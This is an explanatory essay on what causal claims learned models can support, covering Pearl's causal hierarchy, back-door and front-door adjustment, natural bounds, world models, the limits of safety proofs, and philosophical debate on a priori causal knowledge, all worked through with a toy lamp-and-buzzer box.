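# Causal knowledge in learned models: what can be trusted without testing and what requires observation

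## What is causal knowledge in a learned model, and what counts as testing it?

Causal knowledge is knowledge of what a change in one thing would do to another. Someone who knows only that patients on a drug recover more often can forecast recoveries, but to decide whom to treat, they need to know whether the drug causes recovery. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People now routinely ask these models causal questions, such as what a higher dose would do or whether a robot's push will topple a stack of blocks. Some answers follow logically from stated assumptions, some can be settled with ordinary records, and some need an experiment. For others, no data of any kind would be enough.

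To tell these apart, we need an exact account of what a causal claim means. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed an influential one that starts from the mechanisms producing the data.

### Structural causal models and interventions

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a *structural causal model* as a set of variables, a rule that produces each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. The rule for a variable V has the form V ← f(direct causes of V, background factors). The arrow means that changing something on the right-hand side can change V, but forcing V to a new value leaves the right-hand side as it was.

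Suppose a sealed box has a lamp and a buzzer. In each round the lamp is on (X = 1) or off (X = 0), and the buzzer sounds (Y = 1) or stays silent (Y = 0). Here are two ways to wire it.

In model A, the lamp X is set by a fair coin flip and affects the buzzer Y, which copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value. In model B, the lamp has no effect on the buzzer, and a hidden fair coin U affects both. X always equals U, and Y copies U with probability 0.8. U is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlated without either causing the other.

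Someone who only watches the box sees the same frequencies under either wiring. The lamp and buzzer are both on in 40% of rounds, both off in 40%, and each on alone in 10%. So the probability that the buzzer sounds given that the lamp is lit, P(Y=1 | X=1), is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in both models. In model B, the lamp predicts the buzzer this well because it perfectly indicates U.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. Forcing the lamp on is an intervention, written do(X = 1). Formally, it replaces the rule for X with the constant 1 and leaves every other rule unchanged. Under model A, the buzzer copies the forced lamp, and P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.8. Under model B, the buzzer still follows U, which is still a fair coin, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

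| Chance that the buzzer sounds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp seen on | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lamp seen off | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lamp forced on | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lamp forced off | 0.2 | 0.5 |

### Three kinds of causal claim

The top half of the table holds *observational* claims, about what an onlooker sees, and the bottom half holds *interventional* claims, about what happens when someone sets a variable. Pearl's scheme has a third kind, the *counterfactual* claim, about what would have happened in the same case if someone had set a variable differently.

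Suppose the lamp was on in some round and the buzzer sounded. Would the buzzer have been silent in that same round if someone had held the lamp off? In model B it would have sounded anyway. In model A the answer depends on what causes the 20% of misses, which the description left open. Perhaps a single fault, present in one round out of five, inverts the buzzer whether the lamp is on or off. Then the fault was absent in this round, since the buzzer matched the lamp, and with the lamp off the buzzer would certainly have been silent. Or perhaps the buzzer has separate circuits for "lamp on" and "lamp off", each of which fails independently in one round out of five. Then the off-circuit might have failed in this round, so the chance of silence is only 0.8. These two versions of A agree on every row of the table. Switching the lamp on and off, however often, can't distinguish them, because no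 single round can be observed with the lamp both on and off.

Choosing a treatment by comparing observed survival rates can lead to the wrong decision. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented population in which doctors prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure, which occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Survival is 0.74 among those who took the drug and 0.32 among those who did not. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 0.25 would survive, compared with 0.40 if nobody did. The drug harms people who lack the resistance, and the doctors had mostly been giving it to people who had it. Among those who did not take the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. This last figure is counterfactual, and it can be calculated only because the researchers specified every rule of the model.

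*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, observes that a model able to answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional and observational ones, but that the reverse does not hold. For example, a shop cannot predict from its sales data alone what doubling the price would do, because customers would react to the new price.

### What the data leave open

Models A and B belong to the same *equivalence class* relative to passive watching, which is the set of models that an onlooker cannot distinguish using the available data. The class also includes models in which the buzzer follows the lamp in some rounds and the hidden coin in the rest. The onlooker sees the same percentages in all of these models, but the effect of forcing the lamp on can take any value between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on the mix.

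A quantity is *identifiable* when the available kind of data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, so that it has the same value in every model in the equivalence class. Passive data identify P(Y=1 | X=1) but not P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), however long the record. A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues extends this point to structural causal models in general. Forcing the lamp on and off rules out B and the mixtures, but the two versions of A remain, so the counterfactual about a single round is still unidentified.

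Whether this remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the model is used for. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, distinguish strong identifiability, where two models that produce the same observable data must be the same model, from identifiability up to equivalence, where they may differ in ways that preserve the relevant meaning. Their example is a robot facing a red block and a blue block. One model may store the red block in slot 1 and another in slot 2, but if everything else follows the swap, the two make identical predictions and decisions, so the ambiguity is harmless. The ambiguity between A and B is also harmless if someone only wants to guess the buzzer from the lamp, but anyone who wants to make the buzzer sound needs to know which model is right.

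### Where a learned model can hold causal knowledge

*Training* adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error on examples. A network trained to predict the buzzer from the lamp, on rounds that were only watched, will settle on 0.8 when the lamp is on and 0.2 when it is off. The lowest achievable average error is also the same for both boxes, about 0.72 bits per round on the usual logarithmic scale, so low error on such data gives no reason to prefer A to B. The difference between the boxes is U, a *latent variable*, which shapes the data without appearing in it. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) frames learning a world model as recovering such variables.

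Causal knowledge is easiest to read when it is written as explicit equations. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) defines a causal world model as a learned approximation of a structural causal model, in which an action overrides the usual causes of the variable it sets. For the box, a reader could check whether X appears in the rule for Y. The rule might still be wrong, because equations fitted to passive rounds could include X or omit it.

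More often, the knowledge is in a simulator. A *world model*, in the sense most relevant here, is the part of a learned system that predicts how its environment changes, including in response to actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) represents this change as a probability distribution over the next state, given the current state and action. Many such models represent the state in latent form. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires this latent state to summarise more than the current observation, evolve in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflect the consequences of actions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together.

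Taking actions as an input is not enough to meet that requirement, however. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes predicting what follows an action from predicting the action's causal effect. Suppose a type-B box keeps a log that records the lamp as the "action" and the buzzer as the "next state". A simulator trained on the log will predict a sound with probability 0.8 after "lamp on", but an agent that trusts the simulator and presses the switch will hear a sound only half the time. If a person had flipped their own coin to decide when to press the switch, the log would have shown 0.5, and the same training would have taught the simulator that probability. According to Kori and Russo, the prediction counts as interventional if somebody randomised the actions, or if, once the state is known, no unmeasured factor influenced both action and outcome and each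 action had some chance of occurring. Otherwise, they call it "only a predictive conditional". Zhu's distinction between passive video and action-labelled recordings is therefore useful but not enough, because a label does not show why the action happened.

Large language models hold causal knowledge in a looser way, in the text they produce. They are trained to predict the next fragment of text, and Zhu notes that this can implicitly teach them to predict outcomes, because the text contains extensive descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Unlike the onlooker's record, some of this text reports experiments. A model that has learned from the manual for the box may therefore have the wiring right without any access to the box. But it may equally have learned from the guesses of people who only watched the lamp, which can be worded just like the statements in the manual.

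Finally, the knowledge may be implicit in a network's behaviour or in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. An agent rewarded for each sound behaves as if model B were true if it tries the switch for a while and then leaves it alone. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network contains a world model when some simple function, such as a linear one, maps its activations to a simplified state of the world. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, such as a state that the same kind of function could extract from the raw input. They don't consider accuracy sufficient, because a lookup table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly and they see no point in calling it a model of the game. Their definition covers the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later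 work. A network could therefore meet it by encoding lamp, buzzer and even U, yet contain no information about what happens when someone forces the lamp on.

### Claims about the world and claims about the network

When a network models a system, "X causes Y" can be a claim about the network or about the system. For example, if a network is trained on passive rounds from a type-B box, changing its input from "lamp off" to "lamp on" raises its output from 0.2 to 0.8. This experiment shows that the network's input causes its output, but the lamp does not cause the sound in the box itself.

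Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that researchers who explain scientific models slide from one to the other. They separate reliability (the model's predictions match the outcomes) from faithfulness (the explanation matches the model) and hold that even if both are perfect, the model may not work as the phenomenon does. In one of their cases, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The predictions depended partly on the small marker that labels the left or right side of the image. When the researchers exchanged the markers of an infected and a healthy patient's images, the networks' output shifted much more than when they exchanged equally large patches chosen at random. This is good interventional evidence about the network, but it doesn't show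 that the marker has anything to do with the disease, since the positive and negative images had come from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

Claims about the inside of a network come in the same three kinds. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. An observational claim is that certain activations correlate with refusal. An interventional claim is that replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is that a specific change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. Researchers gather evidence about the network with tools such as probes, which are simple predictors trained to read a property from activations, and interchange interventions,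 which swap activations between inputs.

### Four grounds for accepting a causal claim

A test of a claim is an observation that would probably come out differently if the claim were false. By that standard, passively watching a million rounds does not test model A against model B. It therefore helps to ask what a causal claim is based on.

It may rest on *deduction from assumptions*. If the lamp and the buzzer share no hidden common cause, and the buzzer does not drive the lamp, then the observed 0.8 is also the effect of forcing the lamp on, and nobody needs to touch the switch. This inference is valid and needs no test of its own, but any doubt about the assumptions applies to the conclusion too. In a type-B box, the lamp and the buzzer do share a hidden common cause, so the first assumption is false.

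*Passive observation* settles observational claims and can also refute some causal assumptions. If lamp and buzzer had neither a causal link nor a common cause, they would be uncorrelated. That is a *testable implication*, a pattern that the data must show if an assumption is true, and the 0.8 refutes the assumption. Other causal assumptions have no testable implication. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind comparisons of hospital records and marks which ones the records can check. A difference in the mix of patients between hospitals can show up in the records. The records cannot confirm that the same bodily state leads to the same outcome at every hospital, and in the paper's worked example outcomes differ by 9.6 percentage points between sites although the biology is identical.

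*Intervention* tests interventional claims directly. If the lamp is forced on in 100 rounds, model A predicts about 80 sounds and model B about 50, a gap far too large for chance. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove a related result for agents that plan with a learned world model. When such an agent does badly, even an unlimited number of passively recorded episodes may not reveal whether its decision rule or its world model was at fault, because the answer can depend on actions it never tried. Trying those actions can supply the missing information. But experiments also rely on an assumption that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call autonomy, which is that setting one variable leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. They warn that giving a treatment may also change how patients behave or how they report the outcome. In the lamp example, the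 assumption would fail if pressing the switch also jolted the buzzer loose.

The remaining category is *unsupported trust*: accepting a causal claim because the model is accurate, fluent, or scored well on a measure of something else. Specialists do this too. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers on the inner workings of networks and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal claims needed. Five presented a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more partly did so. The ten papers were hand-picked, and a follow-up on thirty papers relied on titles and abstracts, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the habit is. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence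 allowed, which they attributed more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad findings. A claim accepted on trust may still be true. A language model that writes "the lamp sets off the buzzer" is right about every type-A box, but it would write the same sentence if the box were type B.

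## What can be concluded about causes by reasoning alone?

If someone supplies a causal graph, we can deduce the size of a causal effect from observational data. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a dashed two-headed arrow between any two variables that share a hidden common cause. It shows which variables enter each rule of a structural causal model, but not the rules themselves or the probabilities.

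### Adjusting for a common cause

Suppose the box with the lamp (X) and the buzzer (Y) also has a voltage meter on the front. The supply voltage is high in half the rounds, and high voltage makes both the lamp and the buzzer more likely to come on. The lamp itself also affects the buzzer. An onlooker records 1,000 rounds.

| Voltage | Lamp | Rounds | Rounds with a sound | Share with a sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
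| High | On | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| High | Off | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Low | On | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Low | Off | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

Anyone who ignores the meter sees the same record as under models A and B, with a sound in 400 of the 500 lamp-on rounds and in 100 of the 500 lamp-off rounds. But the lamp was mostly on when the voltage was high, so the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 partly reflects the voltage. If someone forced the lamp on in every round, the voltage would still be high only half of the time. The chance of a sound would then be the average of the two lamp-on shares, each weighted by how often its voltage occurs:

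P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

With the lamp forced off, the same sum is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. So the lamp raises the chance of a sound by 0.30, half the difference in the raw comparison.

This is an instance of the *back-door adjustment formula*. With Z standing for the measured variables, it reads:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Bareinboim and colleagues require that no variable in Z be an effect of X, and that Z block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X (a "back door"). Here the only such path runs from the lamp back to the voltage and on to the buzzer, and comparing rounds at the same voltage blocks it. The record must also contain every combination of lamp and voltage, since otherwise one of the shares would be missing.

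Adjusting for an additional measured variable can introduce error. Damp and dust may each blow a fuse and otherwise be unrelated, but among rounds with a blown fuse, a dry box is probably dusty. If damp affects the lamp and dust affects the buzzer, adjusting for the fuse creates a spurious correlation between the lamp and the buzzer.

The answer of 0.30 depends on the graph. Suppose instead that the lamp draws current and so changes the voltage. Then the lamp affects the buzzer partly through the voltage, there is no back door to block, and the effect of the lamp is the full 0.60. Both graphs fit the table exactly. The calculation establishes that if the voltage drives the lamp, and nothing hidden affects both lamp and buzzer, then the effect is 0.30. No experiment could overturn that conditional statement, although one might well show that the voltage does not drive the lamp.

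### Do-calculus

Adjustment is one of many ways to calculate an effect from a graph and a record. Pearl's *do-calculus* (1995) is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". Rule 1 removes an observation that adds no information about the outcome. Rule 2 replaces an intervention with an observation when both give the same information about the outcome. Rule 3 removes an intervention that has no effect on the outcome. To find out whether a rule applies, one erases certain arrows from the graph and looks for any remaining open path.

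The adjustment formula can be derived in three steps. First, by ordinary probability theory, P(y | do(x)) equals the sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). Second, forcing the lamp on does not change the voltage, so by Rule 3 the last factor is P(z). Third, at a given voltage, the buzzer is equally likely to sound whether we see the lamp on or force it on, so by Rule 2 the other factor is P(y | x, z). Neither factor now contains a "do", so we can estimate both from the log.

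The rules also work in some cases where the common cause is hidden. Suppose that a hidden coin affects lamp and buzzer, as in model B, but that the lamp also acts on the buzzer through a photocell, and only through it. The coin does not affect the photocell. Nobody can adjust for the coin, yet the log of lamp, photocell and buzzer is enough:

- The photocell fires in 90% of lamp-on rounds and 10% of lamp-off rounds. No back door connects lamp and photocell, so these are also the effects of forcing the lamp.
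- When the photocell fires, the buzzer sounds with probability 0.85 if the lamp is on and 0.65 if it is off. When it does not fire, the figures are 0.35 and 0.15. Adjusting for the lamp, which is on half of the time, gives 0.75 for a photocell forced to fire and 0.25 for one forced not to.
- Chaining the two effects gives P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

Researchers call this the *front-door* formula. Someone who logged only lamp and buzzer would again have seen the familiar 0.8 and 0.2.

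Intuition is a poor guide to which causal effects can be recovered. Bareinboim and colleagues quote Pearl's recollection of a graph on which neither the back-door nor the front-door method works. Pearl tried every shortcut without success until Bareinboim suggested using the do-calculus, which gave the answer in a few lines.

A set of rules is *complete* if it can derive everything that follows from the premises. For do-calculus, this means that an effect is identifiable from a graph and the available data if and only if the three rules can reduce it to an expression containing only available quantities. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives an algorithm that computes every effect identifiable from passive data, and describes the graphs on which the algorithm must fail. So if no derivation exists, at least two models have the same graph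 and the same observed frequencies but different effects.

Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The models' observed frequencies match exactly, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. On graphs without hidden common causes, every effect is identifiable from the observed frequencies.

Completeness does not show that the graph is correct. It also covers only assumptions that a graph can express. The arrows do not show assumptions about the shape of the rules, such as that the lamp never silences the buzzer, and adding one may allow further conclusions.

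### Bounds that need no causal graph

Suppose that nobody is willing to draw a graph. The observed frequencies still limit what forcing the lamp on could do. Sort the rounds by what the lamp would have done if left alone. In half of them it would have come on anyway, so forcing it on changes nothing, and lamp and buzzer are both on in 0.4 of all rounds, as observed. In the other half the lamp would have stayed off. Nobody has seen those rounds with the lamp on. Perhaps none of them would have produced a sound, or perhaps all of them would, which adds something between 0 and 0.5. So P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) lies between 0.4 and 0.9. In general,

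P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, not y)

where the upper limit is P(x, y) plus the whole of P(not x). *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) calls these the natural bounds and credits them to Robins and Manski, who published them in 1989 and 1990.

Mixtures of models A and B covered only the range from 0.5 to 0.8, but stranger wirings of the box can give values as low as 0.4 and as high as 0.9. *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (2023) shows that the effect is at its upper limit when the intervention would produce the outcome in every case where the cause would naturally have taken the other value, and at its lower limit when it would do so in none of them. In the box, 0.9 requires that the buzzer always sounds when a lamp that would have stayed off is forced on, and 0.4 requires that it never does. In Bareinboim and colleagues' pair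 of models, the answer of 5/8 is exactly the upper limit.

By the same reasoning, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is between 0.1 and 0.6. The lamp's effect, the difference in the probability that the buzzer sounds between forcing the lamp on and forcing it off, is therefore between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The lamp might make the buzzer less likely to sound on average, even though the buzzer sounds four times as often when the lamp is on.

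For any cause and outcome with two values each, the interval of average effects consistent with the observed frequencies is exactly 1 wide, half the width of the range from −1 to 1 that was possible before any data were observed. The interval always contains zero, so observed frequencies alone can never show that a cause has any average effect, in either direction. They can still narrowly bound the average outcome if everyone took an option that most people already choose. If 95% of patients take a drug, and 90% of all patients take it and survive, then between 90% and 95% would survive if everyone took it, but the survival rate if nobody took it could be almost any percentage.

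Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive these bounds under the heading "Bounds with no assumptions" and show that narrowing them requires further assumptions. The heading needs a small qualification, because the derivation assumes what they call the consistency condition, under which forcing X to the value it would have had anyway leaves Y unchanged. The switch that jolts the buzzer loose would violate this condition too, and the lower bound of 0.4 would no longer hold.

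Modest assumptions help somewhat. If the lamp never silences the buzzer, Tian and Pearl's results imply that the buzzer sounds with probability at least 0.5 when the lamp is forced on and at most 0.5 when it is forced off, so the effect is between 0 and 0.8. Experiments help more, even with questions that no experiment answers directly, such as the earlier one about whether holding the lamp off would have silenced the buzzer in a round when both were on. Passive data put no limit on the probability that it would have. With trials on a type-A box added, the same method limits that probability to between 0.75 and 1, a range that includes the answers from both versions of model A. Courts use a cruder version of this argument when they hold an exposure responsible for an illness because it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, if there is no confounding, more than doubling the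 risk does imply a probability above one half that the exposure caused the illness.

### Constraints in a model's architecture

Designers can also build an assumption into the structure of a network. For example, a network might model a collision between two 1-kilogram pucks, the first sliding at 3 metres per second towards the second, which is still. The network predicts the first puck's speed after the collision, and a fixed formula sets the second puck's speed so that the two speeds add up to 3. The total predicted momentum therefore stays constant on every input, both before and after training. We can know this without running the model, as long as the code implements the formula correctly.

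The network's design doesn't establish whether the real pucks conserve momentum. On a rough table, their speeds might add up to 2.6 rather than 3 by the time a camera measures them, and no setting of the network's parameters can reproduce that. Building in the law means the network doesn't have to learn it, but if the law doesn't hold, more training data can't correct the error. Even where the law holds, it doesn't determine each puck's speed, since speeds of 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5, conserve momentum just as well as 1 and 2.

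Symmetries work in the same way. A driving model might have an exact left-right symmetry, so that mirroring the road always mirrors the forecast. That suits the mechanics of a skid but not traffic in a country where everyone keeps to the right. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, leave the choice of symmetries to the engineer and the task. In their example, an ordinary driving controller might ignore clouds, while a backup controller for bad weather might need to respond to them. They also encourage symmetry through a training penalty, which discourages violations without ruling them out, so someone has to measure how well such a network itself obeys the constraint.

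A causal graph can also be built into a network's architecture. If the part of the network that predicts the buzzer receives no input from the lamp's value, directly or indirectly, then changing that value inside the network cannot change the predicted sound. This is certain, but the prediction would be wrong in a type-A box.

### Proofs of safety relative to a world model

The most ambitious use of this kind of reasoning is to prove that an AI system will not cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of designs with three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The designs include a world model because harm depends on outcomes, and without one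 a verifier can only check which outputs follow which inputs.

Suppose the specification for a lamp controller allows the buzzer to sound in at most 60% of rounds. If the world model is model B, a verifier can prove that the controller is safe whatever it does with the switch, because in model B the buzzer sounds in half of the rounds regardless. The proof is valid, but if the controller is attached to a type-A box and keeps the lamp on, it will cause the buzzer to sound in 80% of rounds. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a real case of this kind, in which attackers broke into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

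The paper anticipates the objection that the proof is only as good as the world model, and that the world may be too complex for anyone to build a good enough one. One of its replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe within it over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is a sound deduction, but the proof does not supply ε, which depends on how well the model matches the world.

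Dalrymple and colleagues suggest methods that represent a model's uncertainty by assigning a probability to each of many causal theories in light of the data. But if the data are passive rounds from the box, models A and B predict them equally well, so the odds between the two stay the same as before any data arrived. More computing power makes the calculation of those odds more accurate but doesn't make the odds better supported.

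Another of their replies is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument has two weaknesses. A harmful plan needs a model that is right only about the few things the plan depends on, while the paper's definition of a guarantee requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety. An AI might also have an accurate model that people cannot inspect.

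The paper's last reply is the most persuasive. It argues that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can audit them. A million miles of safe test driving is also poor evidence if other drivers later become more aggressive around self-driving cars. The paper ranks world models partly by how much they have been checked, from opaque learned simulators up to models that someone has verified against the laws of physics. It adds that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

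Later work makes the same point. Peper and colleagues discuss proofs about camera-guided systems in which a generative model produces the camera images. They conclude that such proofs guarantee nothing about the physical world as long as the model's internal state has no clear physical meaning. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that current world models are mostly built for prediction and often leave out the operating assumptions that a safety claim needs. For example, a vehicle validated for good visibility has to keep checking that visibility is still good while it is on the road.

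### Are any causal truths knowable without experience?

Each of these conclusions about the world relies on at least one premise from observation. Philosophers disagree about whether people can know any causal truths *a priori*, meaning without support from experience.

David Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) that knowledge of cause and effect is "not, in any instance, attained by reasonings à priori". A cause and its effect are distinct events, so imagining the first without the second involves no contradiction. Someone who had never seen a collision could imagine one billiard ball hitting another and both stopping dead, or the first bouncing back, and would have no reason to expect one outcome over another. Hume allowed that geometry helps people apply a law of motion to a particular machine, but held that they can discover the law only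 through experience.

In *A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection*, Sober (2011) argued that Hume was only partly right that causal statements need evidence. Sober agreed that we always need evidence to say that one event caused or promoted another. But he held that standard models of natural selection contain statements that one event *would* promote another, and that these are mathematical truths. For example, if lions caught slow zebras more successfully than fast ones, and the zebras' fitness differed for no other reason, fast zebras would be fitter.

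A less obvious case is the biologist Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a generation has 20 males and 80 females, who together have 400 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 20 offspring each and females 5. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and mating is random, parents who produce more sons will have more grandchildren. If the tendency to produce sons is heritable, it will spread until the sexes are equally common. Sober regards this conclusion as following mathematically from the premises.

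Lange and Rosenberg (2011), in *Can There be A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection?*, replied that such statements become a priori only by ceasing to be causal. One of their examples is a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. Anyone can know in advance that she will fail, but the numbers make success impossible rather than causing the failure. They also compared fitness to the "dormitive virtue" of opium, its power to cause sleep. The statement that something with this power would promote sleep is trivially true and does not identify what in the opium causes sleep.

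In *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory*, Elgin and Sober (2015) replied that every causal statement leaves out something important. They also argued that having five sons and five daughters, as a parent in Fisher's model might, is not a hidden power like opium's power to cause sleep. They noted that Lange and Rosenberg never discussed Fisher's model, which is harder to dismiss as trivial.

A different criticism, from Díez and Lorenzano's *Are natural selection explanatory models a priori?* (2015), does apply to it. Any theory yields a priori conditionals if its laws go into the "if" clause. For example, if there is no friction, a body starts from rest, and its weight equals its mass times its acceleration, then it falls ½gt² in time t. This conditional is pure mathematics, but nobody thinks it makes mechanics a priori. Sober had foreseen the comparison and replied that the models of selection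 have only starting conditions in the "if" clause, not empirical laws. Díez and Lorenzano respond that Fisher's conclusion also needs general premises about how a parent's choices translate into reproductive success.

*A priori causal laws* (Bradley, 2016) defends Sober's conclusion in a way that Hume could have accepted. Anyone who knows what "mousetrap" means knows that mousetraps cause the containment of mice, but this is necessary only because of what the word means. A particular arrangement of spring and wood might fail to catch anything, in which case it would not be a mousetrap, and only experience can show whether it works.

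The disagreement is partly about what should be called causal, and it largely leaves unchanged which questions reasoning can settle and which need observation. Sober also leaves it to empirical work to determine what actually caused or promoted a change. A person or a program can deduce from Fisher's premises that the sex ratio would be even, without studying any species. If brothers mate with sisters instead, a similar model predicts an excess of females. Someone has to observe a given wasp species to learn which model applies to it.

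## Can enough passive observation show what an intervention would do?

A biologist can learn whether wasp brothers mate with their sisters by watching them, but even a very long record of observations can't settle every causal question. A longer record reduces errors due to chance, so it measures the observed frequencies more precisely. Models A and B of the lamp and buzzer produce the same frequencies, so a longer record can't distinguish them. Mathematics can answer how often different causal models coincide in this way.

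### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues' *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data leave some interventional claims undetermined, and interventional data leave some counterfactual claims undetermined. A claim is undetermined when another model with the same variables matches the true one on everything the data cover but differs on that claim.

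"Almost all" here means that if someone drew a causal model at random, from any smooth distribution over models, the chance of drawing an exception to the theorem would be zero. Exceptions still exist, just as 0.5 is a possible pick when someone chooses a number between 0 and 1 at random, though the chance of picking exactly 0.5 is zero. Engineers build some exceptions on purpose. For example, if a fair coin sets the lamp and the buzzer always does exactly what the lamp does, then forcing the lamp on and off reveals everything, including what the buzzer would have done in any past round. All the exceptions concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals, and for every model, passive observation alone is not enough to determine what an intervention would do.

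To see why, suppose first that forcing some variable would change another. Then there is a rival model in which forcing one variable never changes another. In that model, a hidden variable selects each complete row of the record as often as it occurs and sets every variable to match. The rival reproduces the record exactly, as model B does for the record of a type-A box.

When no intervention has any effect, as in model B, a rival can differ in what would happen under circumstances that arise only through an intervention. In 40% of model B's rounds, the lamp comes on by itself and the buzzer sounds. Suppose the box were rewired so that forcing the lamp off in exactly those rounds would silence the buzzer. The record would stay the same, because nobody forces the lamp off while the onlooker is watching. But the chance of a sound with the lamp forced off would drop from 0.5 to 0.1.

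One variable can affect another even when the two are completely uncorrelated. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, half of all patients take a drug, and the recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who don't. The drug may be useless, or it may be able to save only one of four equally common types of patient, and patients of that type never take it. In the second case, giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

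A randomised trial would distinguish those two possibilities. Suppose the trial finds a recovery rate of 50% both with and without the drug. Half of the patients might recover whatever they take, while the other half never do. Alternatively, 1% might recover only with the drug and another 1% only without it, with the rest split evenly between those who always recover and those who never do. The two small groups cancel out, so the trial results are the same as in the first case. Bareinboim and colleagues give the extreme version, in which the drug saves half of the patients and kills the other half. If a patient took the drug and died, the first explanation implies that the patient would have died anyway, while the extreme version implies that the patient would have lived without it.

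This kind of cancelling needs some variation in how individual cases turn out. The box whose buzzer always copies the lamp is an exception because it has none. The theorem shows that something remains undetermined, but not how much, and when there is only a little variation, only a little is undetermined. If the buzzer matches the forced lamp in 999 rounds out of 1,000, the bounds described earlier imply that in 99.8% to 99.9% of rounds, the buzzer would sound with the lamp on and stay silent with it off.

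### Knowing the order of events

Because causes come before their effects, timestamps can rule out some rival explanations, though not all. Suppose the lamp in one box trips a photocell, which triggers the buzzer, and each link gives the wrong result one time in ten. A second box, in which the buzzer trips the photocell and the photocell triggers the lamp, can produce exactly the same frequencies. If the lamp is forced on, the buzzer sounds with probability 0.82 in the first box and 0.5 in the second. Someone who knows which event comes first can tell the boxes apart without touching the switch.

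But timestamps can't reveal a hidden common cause. The lamp can come on before the buzzer sounds in model A, model B, and the rewired version of model B. Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that fixing the order of the variables in advance doesn't close either the gap between watching and intervening or the gap between experiments and counterfactuals.

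### Can data verify the missing assumptions?

Data alone leave these gaps, so predicting the effects of interventions from passive observations requires an assumption that those observations can't confirm. Any passive record is compatible with at least two models that disagree about some intervention. An assumption that lets someone infer every effect from the record must exclude at least one of these models, but the record isn't evidence against the excluded model, because that model predicts the record equally well.

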